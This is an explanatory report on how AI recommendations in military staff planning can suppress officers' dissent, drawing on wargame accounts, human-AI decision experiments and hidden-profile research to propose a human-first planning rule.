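# Protecting staff dissent when AI recommendations enter military planning

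## How a staff makes a plan and where an AI recommendation enters

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, develop options and advise a commander, who alone decides. Dissent here means disagreement with a plan or recommendation, expressed to someone who can change it. Staffs were losing some dissent long before computers, because an officer who knows an inconvenient fact may be junior, unsure or late to speak. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add a new way to lose it, because they can give a staff a fluent, finished-looking recommendation before anyone has worked through the problem. The staff may then start from that recommendation and never move away from it. Armies, foreign ministries, courts, airlines and hospitals have tried various procedures for protecting disagreement, mostly without AI in mind. How well those procedures would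 work in a headquarters depends on how a headquarters makes a plan.

### Who sits in the headquarters

A US Army unit of battalion size (several hundred soldiers) or larger divides its staff into numbered sections. In a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers under a colonel, S1 handles personnel, S2 intelligence, S3 plans and operations, and S4 logistics. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* includes transport, supply, ammunition and rations in logistics. An executive officer supervises the sections.

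A staff divides its work among sections because no commander can absorb everything that bears on a decision. Each section holds a slice of that information, as a writer in War on the Rocks puts it, and keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated judgment of what its own area permits. So only one officer may know the fact that would make a plan fail, and the commander cannot know in advance which officer that is.

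Three captains who served on a brigade staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, quote the Army's doctrine that planning is "commander driven" and "staff supported". The commander frames the problem, chooses the approach and accepts the risk, and the staff does not vote. The staff supplies estimates, comparisons and the written order. Under the doctrine of mission command, subordinate units then have some freedom in how they carry out the order.

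### From mission to order

The Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, seven steps that end in a plan or an order. To illustrate the purpose of each step, suppose a brigade must cross a river at either a northern or a southern site.

1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from the division above. The staff collects maps and documents and sends its battalions a warning order, so that they can start getting ready.
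2. Mission analysis. The sections work out what the order requires, both stated and implied, and what limits apply. S4 should establish here which roads can carry which vehicles.
3. Course of action development. The staff builds several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission: cross in the north, cross in the south, perhaps feint at one and cross at the other.
4. Course of action analysis, usually called wargaming. The staff plays each option turn by turn, with the enemy's likely reaction and its own counteraction.
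5. Course of action comparison. The staff weighs the options against common criteria and settles on a recommendation.
6. Course of action approval. The commander accepts, alters or rejects it.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the order, issues it and hands the plan over to the people who will carry it out.

Suppose the brigade uses an AI planning tool, and the tool recommends the northern site. The logistics officer knows that the northern road cannot carry the trucks that haul the bridge, but nobody entered that into the tool. If the brigade goes north anyway, soldiers who cross in boats will be stranded on the far bank without vehicles.

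Staffs leave gaps like this in plans without any AI. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls a rehearsal in Hohenfels, Germany, for a night attack that sent four companies down the same route. When the battalion commander asked for final questions, one company commander asked about the order of march. The senior officers realised that they had missed it and worked one out on the spot. The gap was caught, very late, because the battalion commander asked for questions and a company commander was willing to raise one, and the seven steps do not guarantee that either will happen. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, introduced an Army handbook meant to reverse bad trends in how staffs perform the process at training centres, and reminded staffs that it is not a "check the box staff exercise".

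### Where language models now work

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon personnel access to commercial models for unclassified work. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, reported over 1.2 million users in his May 2026 *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reported more than 1.7 million by 31 August, when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. These are counts of unique users, so they give little indication of how many plan operations. Some do. The department told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, where a much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. The comparison is the department's own and concerns speed.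 Officials do not intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

Combat planning has its own systems. Stanley reported over 50,000 users on Maven Smart System, which commanders use to share a common picture and coordinate targeting. On 25 June the department, by then renamed the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for commanders around the world. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn findings into options for commanders "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action.

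The department says commanders stay in charge of every decision. That promise covers step 6, but most of the arguing in a headquarters happens in steps 2 to 5, and an AI-generated option can reach the commander in seconds, before S4 has updated an estimate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the general point in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They add that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems.

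The three captains, whose brigade of the 101st Airborne Division went through an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, give a more detailed account of how a staff used models in the seven steps. Their staff produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. The Army expects a headquarters to use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinates, so a 23-hour plan suits a mission about three days off. At step 1, a tool extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade issued its warning order within an hour. At step 2, another tool drafted the mission analysis for the sections to correct. Later, the plans officer stood at a map with a headset and talked through the defence for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Within another thirty minutes, a model turned the transcript into a draft order.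 The executive officer also had a tool generate hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them into a staff meeting.

At step 3 the staff did not use the model. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander built the courses of action by hand, which the captains call their most important finding. This choice also matters most for dissent, because the staff had no machine-made option to defer to. Elsewhere the tools made many mistakes, including wrong unit names, phase lines in inverted order, control measures that did not exist, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these because they refused to treat AI output as already checked. It is unclear how many mistakes they missed, or how another brigade would have done with the same mission and no AI.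 The captains are also reporting on their own work, which took place in a training area with good connections and no classified data.

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how instructors and students at the Command and General Staff College used a model at step 4 as the umpire of a wargame. The result is harder to interpret. When they listed every friendly action in detail, the model's rulings kept favouring the friendly side and people had to correct them. A shorter prompt gave more believable results. Then, in the third turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies, and the model left the friendly force at 75% strength and the enemy at 40%. The staff thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for an explanation, they found that the ruling assumed air and artillery support at full effect, while they had assumed much less without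 saying so. They reran the turn with weaker support, friendly strength fell to between 55% and 70%, and they concluded that the model's original ruling had been right.

The exercise usefully exposed a hidden assumption. But rerunning the same model with different inputs shows only that its answers move in a sensible direction, not that 75% was correct. The staff dropped their doubt when given an articulate explanation, and nobody tested the doubt or the explanation independently of the model.

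### How a disagreement gets lost

The logistics officer's objection to the northern site can disappear in at least four ways.

Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgments. The officer sees the recommendation "north" before opening a road map, spends the morning working out how to supply a northern crossing, and never properly considers whether to cross there.

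Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Here the officer has the road report, sees that the tool has rated the route passable, and decides that the report must be out of date. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the danger is greatest when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation under time pressure, as in a fast planning cycle. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warn that language models in particular can mislead by presenting wrong information confidently and inventing justifications for it.

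Deference to rank needs no computer. The colonel has already called the northern site promising, and a captain is reluctant to contradict a colonel.

The pressure to conform to the group comes from peers rather than superiors. Once the intelligence, operations and fires staff have all agreed on the northern option, being the only one to object feels like being wrong.

Anchoring and automation bias change what an officer thinks, while deference and conformity keep officers from voicing disagreement they still hold. A remedy for one pair may do nothing for the other. For example, a commander who invites objections gains little from officers who have already come to agree with the AI recommendation. The two pairs can also combine when the commander presents an AI recommendation, because officers may be swayed by its polish and also defer to the commander's rank.

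The logistics officer objects because the road is too weak, but the plan is lawful and everyone has acted in good faith, so there is no misconduct to report. A misconduct complaint alleges that somebody broke a law or regulation, and it goes to people with the power to investigate. Rules that protect people who report wrongdoing would not get this objection to the colonel in time, and an officer who had to present it as an accusation would probably keep quiet.

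### What independence is worth

An independent judgment is a view formed before its holder learns what the AI, the commander or the group prefers. A little arithmetic shows why it might be worth the trouble. Take two sites, only one of them right, and five officers who each pick the right one 70% of the time, with errors that have nothing to do with one another. If *p* is each officer's chance of being right, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

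10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵

With *p* at 0.7, the group is right about 84% of the time (0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17). If all five members instead adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, the group is also right 80% of the time. Each member is right more often than before, but the group does slightly worse because it now relies on one judgment instead of five.

The result reverses with weaker officers. If each is right 60% of the time, an independent majority is right only 68% of the time, and the staff should follow the AI. Officers break even with this AI when each is right a little over 67% of the time. The same method works for mixed cases if the AI's errors are also unrelated to the officers'.

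| Officers who simply adopt the AI's answer | Majority right, officers at 70% | Majority right, officers at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| One | 86% | 75% |
| Two | 85% | 79% |
| Three or more | 80% | 80% |

When the officers are competent, the best result in the table comes from treating the AI as one voice among five. Once three adopt its answer, the other two cannot change the outcome.

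The model leaves out a great deal. Its percentages are illustrative, and a commander would seldom know the real ones. Officers who went to the same schools and read the same division order will share some of their errors, which lowers the 84%. A staff also has to invent options before choosing between them, so an AI that proposes a third site might be more useful than its accuracy score reflects. In one Air Force trial, a tool built options far faster than human planners did. The commander is also free to ignore the count.

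The river crossing shows another limit of independent judgment. Five officers vote, only the logistics officer knows anything about the road, and north wins four to one. Independence preserves the logistics officer's view but doesn't improve the majority's. That view is useful if the staff discusses the reason behind it instead of just counting votes, because one fact can outweigh four votes.

### Six safeguards and three questions

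Reformers have proposed or borrowed several procedures for keeping that view alive. In the brigade they would look like this:

- Under a human-first rule, the staff write down their own options before anyone opens the tool. A former action officer (a staff officer who handles day-to-day business) argues in War on the Rocks for a version of this in the Pentagon's offices, with officers framing a problem themselves before they turn to AI.
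- Juniors speak first, so that the logistics captain talks before the colonel does.
- Officers submit objections anonymously, and the colonel reads that the road is too weak without learning who wrote it.
- The commander appoints a dissenter, who must argue against the northern site whatever he or she believes.
- A provenance label marks the northern recommendation as the work of an AI.
- A formal dissent channel lets the logistics officer send a written objection past the executive officer, with a guaranteed reply.

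Three questions apply wherever an AI recommendation enters planning. Did the officer form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer? Did that judgment reach the person who decides? Could it still change the plan? An officer may form a judgment first but never voice it, so it never reaches that person. The label on the recommendation does not by itself ensure any of the three.

The last question is largely about timing. If the logistics officer raises the problem with the road at step 3, the staff drops the northern site or finds another route for the trucks, and loses perhaps an hour. If the officer raises it at hour 24, the order has gone out and the battalions are already basing their plans on the northern site, so several headquarters must start again with less time.

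## Human options before the AI's in the Army War College wargames

One way to ensure that officers form their own views is to have them do so before they use the AI. In the summer of 2025, the US Army War College, where senior officers study strategy, tried something close to this with a team of planners. The team still adopted the AI's first plan, and took half an hour to see what was wrong with it.

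### The game of 18 July 2025

A week-long classified wargame in late May had already given the college reasons to be wary. Its Center for Strategic Leadership ran the game with Donovan, a planning assistant made by Scale AI. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that when players asked for a movement time, Donovan guessed a likely figure instead of calculating one. It also reasoned poorly about terrain and lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory.

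The July game was part of a course for officers on theatre army staffs, the headquarters that run Army forces across a region, in this case the Pacific. Because of the earlier trouble, the organisers discouraged the team that had Donovan, a tool running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, from using AI at the outset. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that when the organisers let the team open the tool during an early phase, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team worked from that plan and realised thirty minutes into play that they did not have the resources for it. Even then, one player deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." By Wilcox and Metcalf's account, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing course.

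The team made two errors, which probably need different remedies. For half an hour they were anchored to Donovan's plan, reasoning from it without checking it against what they had. The player who still deferred to Donovan after the flaw came to light showed automation bias, trusting the machine over the available evidence. A written plan of the team's own would have given them something to compare with Donovan's at the start and something to fall back on half an hour later. It is less clear how it would have helped the player who deferred.

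Wilcox and Metcalf mention no such plan, nor any outline, list of options or estimate that the team made before Donovan was available. They say only that the team turned to it as soon as the organisers allowed. As they describe it, the game tested a delay, not a human-first rule, because a delay doesn't require players to do anything and they can use the time to think or just wait.

The evidence is also thin in other ways. It comes from one team in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how a team without Donovan handled the same problem, so the players might have missed the shortage for half an hour without it too. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and use it in an article arguing against handing staff work to AI agents. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably make this kind of mistake less often. But players who seldom catch the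 tool in an error have less reason to check it.

In another game that month, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course used Donovan while working out how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they did not simply adopt it. But the lead facilitator noticed that nobody had raised Taiwan. It was missing from the scenario, the students' papers and Donovan's answers. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as a sign that such models cannot reason beyond their data, but one exercise can't establish that, and the students missed Taiwan too. Having officers write their options before they see the AI's keeps what they already know from getting lost, but it doesn't add anything that none of them has thought of.

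### Experiments on who answers first

Researchers have studied the order of human and AI judgment in much better controlled settings, but their participants were online volunteers, veterinary radiologists, pathologists and shoppers, not staff officers.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. The task was to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered a suggestion with an explanation. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others worked with one of three designs meant to make them think, which the researchers call cognitive forcing:

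- They answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited thirty seconds, behind a message that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion from the start accepted it 64% of the time. The forcing designs, taken together, reduced this to 48% and raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

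Two of these designs match the two readings of the War College game, a delay and a required first answer, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, too few to detect a modest difference, so the result does not show that a delay is just as good. Thirty seconds with a photograph and one question may also prompt more thinking than open time in a wargame. However, the experiment does not prove that writing an answer down works better than waiting.

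Across all the questions, most of which the AI got right, the forcing designs made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56% for finding the ingredient). The more participants trusted and preferred a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. The forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a headquarters made the rule optional, the officers who needed it least would probably be the ones who followed it.

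In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had nineteen veterinary radiologists each examine forty X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the heart or lungs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts with the image, and eight had to record their own diagnosis before the verdicts appeared. The radiologists who saw the verdicts at once accepted 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Their overall accuracy was also nearly the same, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone scored 94%.

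Those averages hide a trade. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, so that the right answer is fairly certain, Fogliato and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right:

| | AI shown with the X-ray | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Answering first gained four points when the AI was wrong and lost two when it was right. If the AI is wrong a share *e* of the time, the rule helps overall when 4*e* > 2(1−*e*), or when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This break-even point is very rough, because the gaps between the groups are about as large as the margins of error. It also counts every mistake equally, whereas a commander would care more about missing the weak road to the northern crossing than about getting three minor timings wrong.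 Still, it seems right that the better the AI, the more the case for a human-first rule depends on how serious the AI's rare errors are.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's answers, which was 5% of the cases where they and the AI had disagreed. In those cases, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. So answering first preserves an officer's mistakes as well as the officer's knowledge, and a logistics chief who has put a view in writing may be slower to ask the intelligence officer about it.

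A more hopeful result is that seeing the AI first made little difference for findings that a senior radiologist had classed as critical for the animal. Radiologists accepted 67% of those flags when they saw the AI first and 65% when they did not. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into diagnoses that mattered. Perhaps officers would also check an AI's plan more carefully in war than in a wargame, but they would have less time to do it.

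### What a first answer leaves open

The newer evidence is most useful on time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in twenty images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The experts were more accurate on average with the AI's help. Their final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which puts them about midway between the two. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

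Doctors use a threshold of 25% tumour cells to decide whether a sample is good enough for a common genetic test. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The AI had corrected a mistake in 29 of them. In the other 38, or 7% of all assessments, the expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The countdown didn't make these reversals more common, but when they happened, the estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

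Everyone in this study answered alone first, so it can't show the effect of order. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary day-to-day variation. The results do suggest that people don't hold firmly to an earlier private judgment, which they have probably half forgotten, when they see a number on the screen. If officers write down options on Monday, they should have those pages in front of them when the AI's options arrive on Tuesday.

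In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI summary's influence depends on whether people see it before or after the material it summarises. Their 278 participants rated each of four Amazon products three times, first after reading the seller's description, then after either an AI summary of customer reviews or a set of the reviews themselves, and finally after the other one. On a five-point scale, the summary moved ratings about half a point more when it came before the reviews than when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

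All these participants had given a rating before they saw any summary, and the summary still influenced them. Reading the reviews reduced that influence. Shopping is very different from brigade staff work, and the experimenters wrote some of the summaries to contradict the reviews. But the result suggests that the logistics officer needs to read the road report before reading the AI's summary of it, and that an opinion formed on little information may not be worth much. The participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had influenced them more. Asking officers afterwards whether the AI swayed them is therefore a weak check.

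People may also abandon their first answer when several AIs agree on a different one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 participants make predictions, such as whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year, before seeing advice from one, three or five AIs. When the AIs agreed, participants relied on them too much, although each AI was right only 70% of the time. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to go along with them. A staff that writes its options first and then opens three tools that all recommend the northern crossing would be in a similar position.

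### The case for letting the machine go first

The strongest evidence against the rule comes from the Air Force trial mentioned earlier, a two-week sprint at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. A writer in War on the Rocks reports that an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of them were viable, meaning they could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces available. Human planners reportedly took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. These results make it harder to justify requiring tired officers to write down their own plans, since about half of those plans won't work.

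The same writer gives several reasons for caution. A single vendor had cleaned the data and converted the written material into a usable form before the software was given the problem, and the minute presumably excludes that work. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution". Experienced people still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some options unworkable. Viability is also a narrow test, because the northern crossing will pass if the system isn't given the weight limit of the northern road.

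The Nellis result weakens one argument for the rule, that human options are likely to be better than the machine's. On a well-prepared problem they may well be worse. The better argument is that officers notice different things, and that an officer who has tried to build a plan knows where it has little slack. The exercise would also add little time, since the brigade at Fort Polk took about 23 hours over each order and 19 minutes is less than 2% of that.

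Requiring staff to do more before they use the AI would quickly take up a lot of time. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 14 students did mission analysis, step 2 of the planning process, by hand in about five hours. Two students with a set of AI agents took two hours, half of it spent setting the agents up. The experimenters rated the AI version 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% if they left out the slides that needed maps and graphics. The AI version lacked some things, including risk assessments, because nobody had told the agents to include them. On those figures, a headquarters that made its staff finish all of mission analysis before using the AI would lose about three hours, and might get a clumsier problem statement.

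Some officers will know too little to write options of their own before seeing the AI's. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) found that students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most during mission analysis and when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. People who know little about a subject are the most likely to rely on AI, as Rosbach and colleagues found with less experienced pathologists, and requiring them to write first will not give them an independent judgment. They may need a smaller requirement, such as listing what they would need to find out.

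### Denzel's several framings

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, offers a different way to use AI's speed. His headquarters is responsible for military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy all at once. Its planners used language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on a classified network, to help define the command's purpose. Each answer was tidy and easy to defend, but each had a flaw, usually that it ranked one of the command's roles below another.

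Because new framings took almost no effort to produce, the planners made several and looked at where each one broke down. Instead of choosing the best fit, they recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, even though that made the structure inconsistent. By Denzel's account, the commander accepted. Denzel wants briefings to normally present several internally consistent framings, each with an analysis of where it fails, so that the commander can see which choices only a commander can make.

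In this case the planners' disagreement with the machine reached the decision-maker and changed the plan. A human-first rule alone guarantees neither. It is less clear whether the planners had formed a judgment before they saw the AI's answers, since Denzel does not describe them writing anything down beforehand. They could tell where each framing failed because they knew the command, but a newly arrived officer might have found all of them convincing. Several framings from one model can also share an omission. If every one had left out Taiwan, as Donovan did on 1 July, comparing them would not have restored it.

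The account comes from one planner, who speaks only for himself, and no other staff tried the same problem without AI. The people planning his campaign also had time to generate a framing, take it apart and start again. Denzel's method is still compatible with a human-first rule. Officers could write their own options before opening the AI, ask it for several more, and then brief where each option fails, including their own.

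### A rule that somebody could check

Denzel complains that staffs say judgment cannot be automated but then treat a coherent AI recommendation as a decision. He wants "auditable" changes in behaviour. Wilcox and Metcalf ask only that people spend time thinking about a problem before "running it by" the AI, which nobody could verify. Chapa and Cantu suggest fixed checkpoints at which planners compare their analysis with the AI's, though their main worry is that staffs will use AI too little. The version below borrows from all of them. It is a sketch, not an existing regulation, and it applies at step 3, when the staff develops courses of action.

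1. **Who writes.** The lead planner and the head of each section write separately, before they meet to discuss options, because groups whose members know each other's preferences tend to share less of what each person knows.
2. **What they read.** Each of them reads the main source documents for their own area, such as the road report, before any AI summary of those documents.
3. **How much they write.** Each has thirty minutes and one page. The page contains one course of action in enough detail for someone else to wargame it, a second that differs in where or when the main effort falls, and one fact from the writer's own area that could sink a plan. An officer outside their specialty may replace the second option with a list of questions.
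4. **The time stamp.** Each writer saves the page to a shared folder that records the time and locks the file.
5. **Opening the AI.** The executive officer unlocks the course-of-action tool when all the pages are in or the thirty minutes are up, and the system logs the moment. Late pages still go in, marked late.
6. **The comparison.** With their own page beside the AI's options, each writer adds a few lines on what the AI noticed that they had missed, what it missed that they had noticed, and whether they have changed their mind. They give a reason either way, since Fogliato's radiologists seldom reconsidered.
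7. **What the commander sees.** The commander gets the pages and the comparisons along with the AI's options, and at least one human option goes forward to the wargame at step 4.

The logistics officer would write a page saying that the northern road cannot carry the bridge trucks, and the colonel would have it before choosing a site. Separate teams could instead write full competing strategies, as they did in Eisenhower's Project Solarium in 1953, but a brigade does not have enough people for that.

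The War College could test this cheaply by giving three teams the same scenario and the same AI tool, with a resource limit missing from the tool's data. One team would open the tool at once, another after half an hour, and the third after half an hour in which it had to write its pages. Timing how long each team takes to find the shortage would separate the effect of writing from the effect of waiting, which the game of 18 July could not do. The test would need several runs, because one team may have a better logistician.

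Officers could easily get around the rule. Someone could ask a chatbot on another computer and type up the answer, and the planning tool's log would not show it. The executive officer could also draft all the pages to save time, though anyone who compared them would see the nearly identical wording.

The token option is harder to catch. An officer who wants to get on with the job writes "cross in the south", adds a line about surprise, and saves the page after two minutes. The page is there with a correct time stamp, but its option will lose any comparison with the AI's. It will then look as if the staff considered an alternative and rejected it, which is worse than having no page at all. A reviewer would have to read the pages and check whether they name units, routes and supplies, and whether another officer could start a wargame from them. Over ten or so plans, the reviewer could also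 count how often the order included something from a human page that was not in the AI's output. If this never happened, either the AI is very good or the pages are empty, and a commander can find out which by reading a few.

People will most likely avoid the rule by getting it waived for lack of time. Sometimes there will be no time, but Rosbach's pathologists gave the AI's estimate the most weight when they were hurried. Only the commander should be able to waive the rule, and the log should record each waiver. Even a commander with twenty minutes to plan could ask each section to write one line naming the fact most likely to make the plan fail, before anyone opens the tool.

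## What groups fail to share, and what a common AI source does to it

Even if every section writes down its strongest fact against a plan, the staff still has to put those facts together, and groups are bad at that. Psychologists study the problem with hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Most groups fail these tasks, even without an AI or a senior officer to defer to.

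### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. They designed Candidate A to be the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every student read the full descriptions. In the others, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each student. The four students still had all eight good points between them, and the instructions warned them that they might have different information.

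Of the groups that read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with divided facts. Discussion did not correct the mistake. In the version that steered students towards B, the share who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Students also left the discussion remembering more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read at the start, but not significantly more of the drawbacks. Seven groups with divided facts did choose A, and each included at least two students who had liked A from the start.

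The students worked from memory, because the experimenters had collected their sheets, and nobody knew who held which fact. Staff officers have notes, running estimates and job titles that show whom to ask about roads, for example, which should help. *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that making clear who knows what was among the measures that improved both the exchange of facts and the final decision. But a brigade staff has far more facts to get through than the students' 48.

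### The river crossing as a hidden profile

In the earlier version of the river crossing, one fact about the road ruled out the northern site. Suppose instead that the northern road can carry the bridge trucks after six hours of repairs. No single fact now settles the question, and five officers hold eight facts of roughly equal weight.

| Who knows it | Fact | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| All five officers | The river is narrowest at the northern site | North |
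| All five officers | The northern site is closer to the objective | North |
| All five officers | Woods hide the approach to the northern site | North |
| Intelligence officer only | An enemy reserve could reach the northern site within an hour | South |
| Operations officer only | Two battalions would have to share one track to the northern site | South |
| Logistics officer only | The northern road needs six hours of repairs | South |
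| Fire support officer only | Most of the artillery cannot reach the far bank in the north | South |
| Engineer only | The northern bank is too soft to launch a bridge without extra matting | South |

Each officer knows four facts, and three of them favour the north, so all five enter the meeting preferring it. Together, the eight facts favour the south by five to three.

All five officers would vote for the wrong site. The calculation that favoured independent majorities assumed that officers' errors are unrelated, but here all five make the same error because they have read the same three facts. A human-first rule would not be enough to prevent this, because each officer could write an honest page before opening the AI tool and all five pages would still recommend the north. The line on each page for a fact that might make a plan fail could prevent the error, provided that somebody reads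 the five lines side by side.

### Why private facts stay private

Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five officers and *p* at 0.3, a fact that everyone knows comes up 83% of the time and a private one 30% of the time. On average the officers will mention 2.5 facts for the north and 1.5 for the south, so the meeting will strengthen the wrong preference. They will mention more facts for the south only if *p* reaches nearly 0.6. The gap between shared and private facts seems to be smaller in real groups. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) recorded discussions in groups of three. Members mentioned 79% of the facts they all knew and 55% of those only one member knew, and they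 repeated the shared facts more often.

People also argue for what they already prefer. Stasser and Titus suggest that people more easily recall facts that fit their preference, and that they feel a duty to defend their choice. The logistics officer favors the northern option like everyone else, and may decide that six hours of repairs is not worth mentioning.

Rank probably makes this worse. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people seem to rate one another as more capable when they talk about things everyone already knows. Experts and leaders need that approval less and more readily bring up facts that only they know. In a headquarters, a new captain has the most reason to repeat what the colonel has just read rather than make a claim about a road that nobody else can confirm.

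*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which group members had identical preferences and were paid for good choices. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time. So a staff can't assume that officers who all want the mission to succeed will share what they know.

Nicholson and colleagues report a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. How fully groups pooled their private facts correlated with the quality of their decisions at 0.56, which is large for this kind of research and corresponds to about 31% of the variation. How much the discussion focused on private facts had a weaker correlation with decision quality, at 0.25. But groups that pool more may also be more patient or more able, so a commander can't infer from the correlation how much a staff would gain by pooling more. Nicholson and colleagues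 also cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would choose wrongly even after exchanging every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the choice they have already made.

People also make worse decisions when they know what their colleagues prefer. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) told some participants which option the other members of their group supposedly favoured, and told others nothing. Everyone then received all the facts the group held. According to Nicholson and colleagues, 28% of those told the preferences found the best option, compared with 61% of those who were not. Those told the preferences paid less attention to the facts, even when one of the invented colleagues favoured the right answer.

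The same thing happened face to face. *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010) describes sixty groups of three students choosing among job candidates. Groups that exchanged facts before preferences chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that began with preferences. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with preferences.

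Many staff briefings probably begin that way too, with the recommended course of action on an early slide. The human-first rule sketched earlier has a related weakness. It puts every officer's page in a shared folder, where colleagues can read one another's preferred options before they meet. Colleagues should not be able to open the pages until the section heads have each presented their facts.

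### Groups that start out disagreeing

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A. In some groups, they divided the facts so that two students would lean towards B and two towards C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups steered towards B alone. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no evidence that disagreement helped.

Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which did not reliably produce it. Two decades later, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a better test, in which students chose a long-haul pilot from four candidates, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. The researchers asked each student privately for a preference, then put together groups of three that agreed or disagreed.

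| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
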